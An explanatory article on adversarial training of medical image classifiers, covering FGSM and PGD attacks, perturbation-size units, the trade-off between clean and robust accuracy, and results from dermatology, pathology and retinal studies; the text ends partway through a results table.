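# Adversarial training of medical image classifiers: the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, and adaptive perturbation sizes

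## What do adversarial training and perturbation size mean for a medical image classifier?

Adversarial training is a method of training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail. It grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that image classifiers with excellent test results would mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) rank it as the most effective defence in practice, though far from a complete one. Medical image classifiers, which sort skin photographs, X-rays, CT slices and images of the retina by diagnosis, have the same weakness. Adversarial training makes them harder to fool, but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. The results depend heavily on the perturbation size, written ε, which is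 the largest change the algorithm may make to a training image. Most studies use one fixed ε for every image, but some vary it from image to image or from one stage of training to the next.

One example of medical image classification is telling melanoma from a benign naevus (a mole) in a close-up photograph of the skin. The usual tool is a convolutional neural network, which slides small numerical filters across the image, passes the results through many more layers of filters, and outputs a probability for each diagnosis. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong those probabilities are, where x is the image, y the correct diagnosis and θ the network's adjustable weights. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. If the network gives a melanoma image a 0.9 probability of being melanoma, the loss is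 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Training makes many small changes to θ, each in a direction that lowers the average loss.

An image is a list of pixel values, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per value. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier gives melanoma and naevus equal probability. With two diagnoses, the loss there is 0.69. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary. Ordinary training often leaves the boundary very close to the images, according to *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), so a small change to the pixel values in the right direction moves an image across it.

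### The attacks

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define an adversarial example as a deliberately altered image x′ that is within a distance ε of the original x and for which the classifier's output is not the correct label y. To find one, an attacker computes gradients of the loss, as in training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.

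The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. In the form that Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification*, give,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss at x. If the loss were linear over the whole distance, no other change within ε would raise it more. In a deep network the loss is not linear, so a direction that increases it at x may no longer do so halfway along.

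Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bend by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here η is the step length and Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the edge of the permitted region if a step takes it further than ε from the original. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. Li and colleagues start from the clean image and take seven steps of 0.15 within a limit of 0.3. The IMA implementation starts from a randomly shifted copy, clips every value to the valid pixel range, and uses 20 steps for training and 100 for testing. According to the IMA paper, the attack uses the sign of the gradient when ε is measured by the L∞ norm. Under the L2 norm, the other common measure, the attack instead divides the gradient by the gradient's length, so pixels with a stronger effect on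 the loss move further.

Testing a classifier with only a single-step attack can greatly overstate its robustness. Li and colleagues trained six networks on unaltered skin images of three lesion types (melanoma, benign keratosis and naevi). The networks' average accuracy was 73.96% on clean test images, 55.15% under the single-step FGSM attack and 12.34% under 20-step PGD.

The best-known demonstration on melanocytic lesions alone is *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues. They took ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained it further to separate benign from malignant lesions. It classified 87.6% of the test images correctly. After 20 steps of PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.02, it classified none correctly, and its average confidence in the wrong diagnosis was 100%. This attack was white-box, meaning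 the attacker can compute gradients on the network being attacked. For a black-box attack, they computed the changes on a separately trained network with the same architecture and reused the resulting images, which reduced accuracy to 37.9%. Accuracy on chest X-rays and retinal photographs also fell to zero under the white-box attack.

### Two ways of training on attacked images

The obvious remedy is to put such images into the training set with their correct labels. Adversarial-only training uses nothing else. Its objective is

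min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The formula, read from the inside out, describes a loop. The algorithm takes a small batch of images and runs an attack, normally PGD, to look for the permitted change to each image that gives the highest loss under the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats the process with new attacks because the weights have changed. Seven-step PGD adds seven gradient computations per image to every update. Bai and colleagues put the total training time at 3 to 30 times that of ordinary training. PGD finds a high loss within the limit but doesn't prove that it is the "max" in the formula, so the trained network isn't guaranteed to be robust.

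Mixed training keeps the clean image in play by minimising a weighted sum:

α · L(θ, x′, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x, y)

Setting α to 1 gives adversarial-only training, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. Li and colleagues use 0.5. Ma and Liang (2022) also use 0.5 in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, where they write the loss as the average of the two terms. Bai and colleagues trace this mixture to the first papers on adversarial examples. They date the min-max objective, which came later, to 2015 and its PGD version to 2018.

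Papers name the kinds of adversarial training inconsistently. Li and colleagues use "AT" for adversarial-only training and "SAT", short for standard adversarial training, for mixed training. Ma and Liang use "SAT" the same way. Dong and colleagues use "standard adversarial training" for the min-max objective, which is adversarial-only. Bai and colleagues also treat that objective as the standard, but call it PGD-AT. The IMA paper calls mixed training "vanilla adversarial training" and uses labels such as "adv10" for a training perturbation size of 10. A reader has to check the loss function to know which kind "SAT" refers to in a results table.

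### Three things that "accuracy" and "generalisation" can mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack, and it can be interpreted only if the type of attack and the perturbation size are known. Robust accuracy is meant to measure the worst case, so Bai and colleagues want it tested against a strong attacker with full knowledge of the network. Any real attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is at best an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, is designed to catch such overestimates. Both measures count a missed melanoma and a false alarm over a mole as one error each, though few dermatologists would consider them equally serious.

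When clinicians ask whether a model generalises, they usually mean external generalisation, which is performance on images from other hospitals, cameras or patient populations. The literature on adversarial training uses the word differently. Li and colleagues define "generalization accuracy" as the proportion of correct predictions on the test set, which is the same as clean accuracy, and their test images come from the same public collection, HAM10000, as their training images. When they report that a method preserves generalisation, they mean that it loses little clean accuracy on that collection.

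Bai and colleagues distinguish three senses of "generalization". "Standard generalization" is clean accuracy. "Adversarially robust generalization" concerns the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. The third sense is resistance to kinds of attack that were not used in training. None of these covers what a clinician means by the word, which is whether the classifier works on images from another hospital's camera, because the survey assumes throughout that training and test images start from the same distribution.

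### How large is a perturbation of a given size?

A norm reduces thousands of pixel changes to one number, which can then be compared with ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit lets every pixel value change by up to ε at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. An L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so an attacker can change the whole image slightly or concentrate most of the change in a small patch.

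A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255. An L∞ size of 8/255, a usual choice for everyday photographs, lets each value change by up to eight levels. If every value changes by eight levels, the L2 length of the change is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2.

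Li and colleagues train with an L2 perturbation size of 0.3. Spread evenly over the same image, that is 0.3/388 per value, a root-mean-square change of about 0.2 of a grey level. This limit allows an overall change about forty times smaller than the limit of 0.031 per value, even though 0.3 is the larger number.

A change of a fifth of a level, spread evenly, would be lost if the picture were saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, because every value would round back to where it started. An attacker can do better by concentrating the change in fewer values. The same budget allows a change of one full level in about 5,850 of the 150,528 values, or a change of 76 levels in a single value. An L∞ limit of 8/255 forbids the 76-level change, so each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. The conversion for Li and colleagues is illustrative, since their paper gives neither the input size nor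 the pixel scale.

The number of pixels changes the exchange rate:

| Image | Pixel values | L2 length if every value moves 8 grey levels | Root-mean-square change under an L2 size of 0.3, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 320 × 320, grey | 102,400 | 10.0 | 0.24 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.20 |

Popular test sets of clothing and everyday objects use the two small formats, and the field developed its usual practices on images of about that size. An L2 perturbation of 0.3 is perceptible in a thumbnail but barely changes a clinical photograph.

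The medical papers differ from one another just as widely. On CT slices of 224 by 224 pixels, the IMA paper uses L2 sizes up to 30 for training and testing. Its best fixed size was 10, more than thirty times the figure of Li and colleagues. Ma and Liang, who outline organs and locate structures rather than diagnose whole images, try fixed L2 sizes from 1 to 40. Their experiments on the hippocampus, the prostate and blood cells all include a size of 10. That size allows a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.21 on hippocampus slices of 56 by 40 pixels and 0.03 on prostate slices of 320 by 320 pixels, in the units of the pixel values.

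The units of ε also depend on how the image is preprocessed. Many programs subtract the mean from each pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before the network receives the image. If the standard deviation is 0.25, every distance is four times as large as on the 0-to-1 scale, although the picture is the same. To compare ε values from two papers, such as 0.3 and 10, a reader therefore needs the norm, the image dimensions, the number of colour channels and the pixel scale.

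Both the L2 and L∞ norms ignore the inner structure and patterns of adversarial changes, since randomly shuffling the changes among the pixels leaves both norms unchanged. Ma and Liang defend their choice of L2 by pointing out that L∞ ignores this structure, but that isn't a reason to prefer L2. Neither norm measures what a dermatologist would notice, and the choice looks more like convention than principle.

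### Who would attack a medical classifier?

The usual example is billing fraud. Finlayson and colleagues set it in American dermatology, where practices earn more by performing more procedures. They cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than three thousand unnecessary operations. If an insurer tried to prevent such fraud by paying for an excision only when a trusted classifier confirmed the diagnosis from the photograph, a dishonest practice could add a small perturbation to pictures of harmless moles so that the classifier labels them melanoma. Submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma would be simpler but riskier, because skin photographs are distinctive enough for software to detect a mismatch or a repeat. The perturbed picture still shows the right patient. If the practice chose borderline lesions, on which specialists disagree, a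 human reviewer would have little basis for disputing the diagnosis.

An insurer could have the opposite incentive. If it had to cover eye surgery after a positive classifier result, it might perturb mildly positive retinal images to reduce the number of operations. A drug company might alter the scans that measure tumour size in a trial. Finlayson and colleagues described all of these in 2018 as hypothetical cases. They depend on someone having access to the image between the camera and the classifier. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest a defence that requires no retraining, in which the camera stores a digital fingerprint of each image at capture so that any later alteration can be detected.

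A fraudster can also make changes larger than ε. Finlayson and colleagues tested visible patches that are computed in advance and can be pasted onto any image. These patches cut accuracy on skin lesions to 1.37%, even when built using a different network. Training against small, spread-out changes doesn't guarantee protection against such patches.

A second reason to run these attacks is to test a diagnostic system's robustness, which Dong and colleagues list as a motive alongside manipulating its results. A classifier that withstood every change up to ε would also withstand accidental changes of that size, such as those from sensor noise or compression. The IMA paper argues that random noise can also produce an adversarial example, so the threat exists even without an attacker. This must be rare for small perturbations, because adversarial examples fill only a small part of the space around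 an image, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, and random noise seldom points in the worst direction.

How useful the stress test is also depends on ε. Random noise of one grey level per value in a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 length of about 1.5. This noise is invisible, but its length is five times a limit of 0.3, so passing the worst-case test at 0.3 doesn't guarantee that a network can handle it. A change of camera or lighting changes the pixel values much more.

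## Why can adversarial training lower accuracy on clean images?

On everyday photographs, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and larger perturbations lower it more. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SORA* using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten everyday categories. After ordinary training, their 18-layer network classified 92.94% of the clean test photographs correctly and none under PGD attack. They then trained it at four L∞ sizes with several fast methods, which attack each image with a single gradient step. These included their own method, SORA, which adjusts the length of the step during training, and the earlier N-FGSM, which adds a large amount of random noise before the step.

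| Training size | SORA, clean accuracy | SORA, accuracy under PGD | N-FGSM, clean accuracy | N-FGSM, accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.85% | 66.86% | 87.40% | 66.44% |
| 8/255 | 79.90% | 48.64% | 79.05% | 48.73% |
| 12/255 | 72.18% | 37.32% | 69.36% | 37.54% |
| 16/255 | 67.66% | 27.12% | 61.20% | 29.23% |

The network loses about 5 points of clean accuracy at ε = 4/255, 13 at 8/255, and between 25 and 32 at 16/255, depending on the method. Both methods can change individual pixel values by up to three times ε, because neither projects the image back to within ε after the step. These larger changes don't account for the loss, because training with ten steps of PGD, which does stay within ε, gave almost the same clean accuracy at 8/255 (79.37%).

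Teymourian and colleagues don't state the size of the test attack alongside the PGD figures, but it almost certainly grew with the perturbation size used in training. Otherwise the network trained at 4/255 would have withstood an 8/255 attack far better than the network trained at 8/255, which is implausible. The falling figures therefore reflect stronger attacks, and they don't show that training with larger perturbations makes a network less robust.

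In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that clean accuracy declines on both handwritten digits and photographs as the perturbation size used in training rises. The decline persisted when every training batch also contained clean images, so leaving clean images out of training can't be the whole cause.

### Clean error and boundary error

A classifier gets an attacked image wrong for one of two reasons. Either it already misclassified the clean image, or it classified the clean image correctly but the decision boundary lies within ε. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2019 work Bai and colleagues summarise, turned this into a sum:

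robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and clean error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier classifies correctly until an attack pushes them across its decision boundary.

After ordinary training, Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a clean error of 7.06% and a boundary error of 92.94%, since it misclassifies every image under AutoAttack. After PGD training at 8/255, the clean error is 20.63% and the boundary error is 33.22%. PGD training therefore cut boundary error by about 60 percentage points but raised clean error by nearly 14. The true boundary error after PGD training may be higher than 33.22%, because AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples.

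The sum does not imply that clean error must rise when boundary error falls. A classifier that put every image on the correct side of the boundary, and more than ε away from it, would have no clean error and no boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues built a training method on the split, called TRADES. It minimises

L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network outputs for image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, and equals zero when they match. The first term lowers clean error. The KL term lowers boundary error by penalising any difference between the output on the clean image and the output on its worst attacked copy. The weight 1/λ sets how much clean error the training will accept in exchange for stability.

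Mixed training also adds a term for the attacked image, but it compares the network's output on that image with the correct diagnosis, whereas TRADES compares it with the network's own output on the clean image. Bai and colleagues consider this a weakness of TRADES because the penalty pulls the two outputs together even when the clean one is wrong. If the network mistakes a melanoma for a naevus, the penalty makes that mistake more stable.

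A classifier can also reduce its boundary error to zero by giving every image the same diagnosis. Something like this seems to have happened on PathMNIST, a public dataset of about 107,000 colorectal tissue images of 28 by 28 pixels in nine classes. Teymourian and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on it with TRADES, keeping 1/λ at 6, the value its inventors recommend for CIFAR-10. In all three runs, two of the four scored exactly 18.64% both on clean images and under every attack. A network would get the same scores if it put every image into a class making up 18.64% of the test set.

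In the same experiments, TRADES and PGD training performed almost equally on CIFAR-10. TRADES reached 78.45% accuracy on clean images and 46.50% under AutoAttack, compared with 79.37% and 46.15% for PGD training. Bai and colleagues report a much larger advantage for TRADES on that dataset, a 10% reduction in error.

### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the features a classifier uses. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any feature that helps predict the label, even weakly. If a small perturbation can reverse some of these features, a robust classifier can't rely on them and loses the accuracy they provided. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial problem simple enough to solve exactly.

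Each example in the problem has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is almost useless on its own, but if d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label in 99.87% of examples. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

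An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that much against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is then right in only 0.13% of examples. The same attack can't flip the sign of the first feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

A cleverer combination of the features doesn't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an L∞ attack with ε ≥ 2η is at most

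δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 19%. It comes from the 5% of examples whose first feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all examples, so even if all its errors are among the misleading ones, it gets only a fifth of those wrong. On the other four-fifths, its prediction follows the weak features instead of the first one.

The attacker exploits the classifier's reliance on the weak features by making them look like those of the opposite label. In the 95% of examples whose first feature is correct, the weak features now conflict with it. The classifier still follows the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases, but this time they are wrong. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of these examples correctly, which is 19% of all examples. In the remaining 5%, the first feature was already wrong, and the attack makes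 the weak features wrong too.

The cap on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and 95% when clean accuracy is 95%. A classifier reaches 95% on both by using only the first feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier, adversarial training leads to this solution, while ordinary training leads to more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. More data would not raise the cap, because it applies even to a classifier with full knowledge of the distribution.

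The theorem is proved for an invented distribution, and the claim that real images resemble it is a conjecture. Tsipras and colleagues tested this claim with a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored them. A classifier trained without adversarial examples on only the well-correlated pixels was still robust. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theorem predicts.

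Their evidence is more indirect for deep networks. They mapped which pixels most affect the loss. The maps followed edges and other visible structures in adversarially trained networks but looked like noise in ordinary ones. Their model also predicts that an attack computed on one network will often fool another, since both rely on the same weak features. That fits the black-box attack of Finlayson and colleagues on skin images, although their two networks had the same architecture, which would make transfer easier under almost any theory.

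The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes such features as sufficient for good clean accuracy but brittle. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether a fundamental trade-off exists.

Some medical images may fit the model better than everyday photographs do. A horse has a large, distinctive outline, but the difference between two kinds of tissue, or between an early melanoma and an irregular naevus, may lie partly in faint texture spread over many pixels. An L∞ limit lets an attacker alter that texture everywhere at once. Teymourian and colleagues name fine texture as one reason why PathMNIST and TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, are hard to learn robustly. They didn't measure how much of the loss comes from texture, so this explanation remains a conjecture. One way to check it, based on the experiment with digits, is to train a network in the ordinary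 way on images without the faint texture and measure how much clean accuracy it loses.

### Overlapping neighbourhoods

Suppose an image of a melanoma and an image of a naevus are a distance d apart. If ε is larger than d/2, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. The classifier gives that image only one label, so it can't label every image within ε of the melanoma as a melanoma and every image within ε of the naevus as a naevus.

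Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to overlaps like this. They argue that at a perturbation size of 8/255, the neighbourhood of a CIFAR-10 bird image contains images of deer, so a network that is robust around the bird must misclassify those deer when they appear in the test set. Their method, IAAT, therefore gives each image its own ε.

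When two images from different classes are a distance d apart, their ε-neighbourhoods overlap once ε exceeds d/2. While ε is still below d, a classifier can label both clean images correctly, but it cannot be robust around both. Once ε reaches d, each image lies inside the other's neighbourhood, so a classifier that is robust around one must misclassify the other.

Adversarial-only training can lower clean accuracy earlier than that. If nine almost identical naevi lie at distance d from one melanoma, and ε is slightly above d/2, training can protect either the naevi or the melanoma, but not both. Protecting the naevi gives the lower average loss. The attack then succeeds on the melanoma even if the clean image is classified correctly, and adversarial-only training, unlike mixed training, has no term that rewards a correct answer on the clean image. In an unbalanced dataset, this would tend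 to reduce clean accuracy on the rarer diagnosis. This argument is a deduction from the geometry, and real networks may behave differently.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers evidence against overlapping neighbourhoods as the cause on ordinary images. It measures the distance between images of different classes in four datasets. In all four, the smallest such distance is much larger than 2ε for the usual values of ε, so the neighbourhoods don't overlap.

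The paper then proves that when classes are separated, a classifier can avoid the trade-off entirely. This classifier finds the nearest image of each class to a given image and picks the class whose image is closest. If classes lie at least 2r apart, an attacker who changes an image of a bird by less than r leaves it less than r from the bird class and more than r from every other class, so the answer stays correct. The paper also includes proof-of-concept networks that reach high clean accuracy and high robustness on some of the datasets.

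Nobody can build that classifier from training images alone. It requires the distance to every possible bird, including birds nobody has photographed, and a new bird may well be closer to a deer in the training set than to any bird there. The measured separation between classes can also shrink but not grow as a collection expands, because new images may form closer pairs.

This means Balaji and colleagues could still be right, since their deer images are not in the training set. But they illustrate their claim with only a few images and don't count how often neighbourhoods overlap. The separation measurement is stronger evidence for everyday photographs, and it suggests that the loss of clean accuracy on them isn't inevitable.

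The same measurement limits what the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues can explain. In their artificial problem, the weak features of the two labels overlap, so the classes are not separated. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to classes that are. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, trained networks may still depend on fragile features and lose accuracy when adversarial training takes these away.

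Researchers could make the same measurement on a medical dataset by finding the nearest image with a different diagnosis for each image and comparing half that distance with ε. Teymourian and colleagues say that PathMNIST and TissueMNIST have "shorter inter-class distances" than CIFAR-10, but the figure they cite shows only sample images and their perturbations, so they don't support the claim with measured distances.

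A small calculation shows why medical images might differ from photographs here. Take a greyscale scan with a faint nodule of 10 by 10 pixels that is 12 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, and the same scan without the nodule. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance between the scans is 12/255, so their neighbourhoods overlap at any perturbation size above 6/255, including the usual 8/255. Their L2 distance is √100 × 12/255, or about 0.47, so they overlap at any L2 size above 0.24, including the 0.3 that Li and colleagues used, if their images use the same scale. An L2 size of 10 would let an attacker change every pixel in the patch to any shade, and so remove any nodule that small.

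Images in a real collection may still be far apart, because scans of two different patients differ everywhere. But the same scan without its nodule could also exist, and a doctor would label it differently. Teymourian and colleagues reduced ε to 3/255 for the greyscale images of TissueMNIST partly out of a similar concern about accidentally changing the true label.

Ambiguous labels can cause overlap even when no lesion is small. If specialists disagree about borderline moles, two nearly identical photographs may have different diagnoses, and no useful ε is small enough to stop the regions around them from overlapping. One such pair would bring the minimum distance between classes in the whole dataset close to zero, so the share of images with a close neighbour of another class would be a more informative measure.

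### Too few images or too small a network

If an accurate and robust classifier exists for everyday photographs, training must be failing to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes that view: "we just struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well". The paper works mostly with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can't change by more than the input image does. If the correct class scores far enough above the others, no attack within ε can change the prediction. The share of images that meet this condition is a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy.

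Theory suggests that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that supports this. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) reviews later work on Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of classifiers can fit random labels. Families with higher complexity generally need more training examples before their test performance matches their training performance. The complexity for attacked images is never lower than for ordinary images, and it depends on the number of dimensions. A clinical image of 224 by 224 pixels has about fifty times as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the shortage of data could be worse in medicine, but these general bounds can't predict the size of the loss of accuracy.

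Experiments by Tsipras and colleagues complicate the idea that a lack of data causes the drop in clean accuracy. They trained networks both adversarially and in the ordinary way on increasing numbers of images. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, more clearly on handwritten digits than on photographs. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

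Their explanation is that a small training set isn't enough to learn a good ordinary classifier, so attacked copies of the images act as useful extra data. With more images, the ordinary classifier improves faster than the adversarially trained one, so the loss of clean accuracy is largest where data are plentiful, at least over the range they tested. A small medical dataset might therefore lose little accuracy or even gain some, as long as the perturbations don't alter the features that distinguish the diagnoses.

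Teymourian and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether network size explains the lower clean accuracy, although they didn't set out to test this. They trained the 18-layer network and a 28-layer one with ten times the usual number of channels in each block. The table compares ordinary training with ten-step PGD training, with ε set to 8/255 for every dataset except TissueMNIST, where it was 3/255.

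| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | 92.94% | 79.37% | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 layers, wide | 93.99% | 83.34% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 layers | 73.89% | 53.57% | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 layers, wide | 76.78% | 57.97% | 18.8 |
| PathMNIST | 18 layers | 88.20% | 77.62% | 10.6 |
| PathMNIST | 28 layers, wide | 89.45% | 79.16% | 10.3 |
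| TissueMNIST | 18 layers | 70.54% | 57.75% | 12.8 |

The larger network reduces the drop in clean accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and one and a half on CIFAR-100. On PathMNIST, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Limited network capacity therefore seems to explain a small part of the drop on photographs and no visible part on this one medical dataset.

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 500 instead of 5,000. The loss of clean accuracy is about seven points larger on CIFAR-100. Having less data per class could explain this, but the classes are also more alike, and the comparison can't show how much each factor contributes. The same problem arises with rare diagnoses, because a rare lesion often has few training images and also resembles a common one.

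The network lost almost as much clean accuracy on TissueMNIST as on CIFAR-10, even though the perturbation size was less than half as large and TissueMNIST has 165,466 training images, over three times as many as CIFAR-10. A low total number of images can't explain this loss. However, TissueMNIST is the most unbalanced of the datasets Teymourian and colleagues used, so its rarer cell types may still have too few training images.

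Networks can also overfit to the attacks, which Bai and colleagues attribute to training only on adversarial images. An overfitted network withstands attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new images. Overfitting explains low robust accuracy more directly than it explains low clean accuracy.

Mislabelled training images could be one reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. An ordinary network can memorise a mislabelled mole by bending its decision boundary tightly around that image, which affects few others. To memorise the same image, an adversarially trained network has to give the wrong label to everything within ε of it, so it may misclassify more of the correctly labelled images nearby. This explanation is also based on reasoning, not measurement.

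### Training that breaks down

Some of the lost accuracy comes from training failures. Methods that use a single gradient step can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero within a few passes through the training images, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on clean images to the fixed perturbation size, a problem they call epsilon overfitting. When every training attack moves an image by the same large amount in the same direction, the network can lower its loss only at the points those attacks reach, leaving other nearby points unprotected. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM, and it classified 91.33% of images correctly under FGSM at 5/255 but only 38.17% at 3/255, although the smaller attack should be easier to resist. Under PGD at 5/255, its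 accuracy was 0.04%.

Catastrophic overfitting harmed clean accuracy in their own PathMNIST results, although they describe it as harmless. The 18-layer network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, correctly classified only 36.54% of clean tissue images but 80.81% of FGSM-attacked ones. Their description is roughly true of CIFAR-10, where the FGSM-trained network kept a clean accuracy of 83.80%, compared with 79.37% for PGD training.

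PGD training at the same perturbation size kept clean accuracy on PathMNIST at 77.62%. About 41 of the roughly 52 points lost with FGSM training were therefore due to the breakdown of that method, which needs less compute, and were not necessary for robustness.

SORA counters the breakdown by varying the step length. On PathMNIST it kept 84.88% clean accuracy, about seven points more than PGD training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 35.54%, compared with 50.70% for PGD training. When Teymourian and colleagues switched off the rule that chooses the step length, clean accuracy rose to 89.93%, but accuracy under PGD attack fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. A small loss of clean accuracy may therefore simply mean that the training attacks were too weak to make the network robust.

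## How much accuracy is lost on medical images, and what does the loss depend on?

Published losses of clean accuracy on medical images range from zero to more than 40 percentage points. Most are between 3 and 13 points, and several of the largest seem to come from failed training runs. The studies used different images, networks and perturbation sizes, so a difference in loss between two studies seldom has a single cause.

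### The measurements

In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (2022), Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues trained residual networks (ResNets) of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on three types of medical image. These were chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, skin images with or without melanoma, and four classes of retinal scan made by optical coherence tomography (OCT). They first trained each network normally from random weights, then continued with adversarial-only PGD training. The 2024 survey by Dong and colleagues includes a benchmark on Messidor, a set of 1,200 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, and on the 2,750 skin images of ISIC 2017.

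Two newer studies report larger losses. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) trained five architectures to separate benign from malignant lesions in 3,297 skin images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applied TRADES to five datasets from MedMNIST, the collection of small medical images that includes PathMNIST. The second study tried 12 to 32 training settings per dataset, so poor tuning is less likely to explain its losses.

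The table gives results for PGD training, except for the two TRADES rows from 2026. All perturbation sizes are L∞ limits in grey levels, so 8 means 8/255.

| Study | Images and classes | Network | Training ε | Clean accuracy before → after | Loss in points | Robust accuracy (test ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Chest X-ray, 2 | ResNet-8 | 3 | 97.4% → 94.0% | 3.4 | 82.1% (10) |
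| | Chest X-ray, 2 | ResNet-50 | 3 | 96.9% → 89.9% | 7.0 | 61.1% (10) |
| | Skin, 2 | ResNet-8 | 1 | 95.5% → 88.1% | 7.4 | 82.4% (1) |
| | Skin, 2 | ResNet-50 | 1 | 95.2% → 89.6% | 5.6 | 74.9% (1) |
| | Retinal OCT, 4 | ResNet-8 | 10 | 95.5% → 78.1% | 17.4 | 47.3% (4) |
| | Retinal OCT, 4 | ResNet-50 | 10 | 95.2% → 88.7% | 6.5 | 68.0% (4) |
| Dong and colleagues | Messidor, 2 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 71.3% → 58.8% | 12.5 | 42.1% (8) |
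| | Messidor, 4 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 50.0% → 46.7% | 3.3 | 28.3% (8) |
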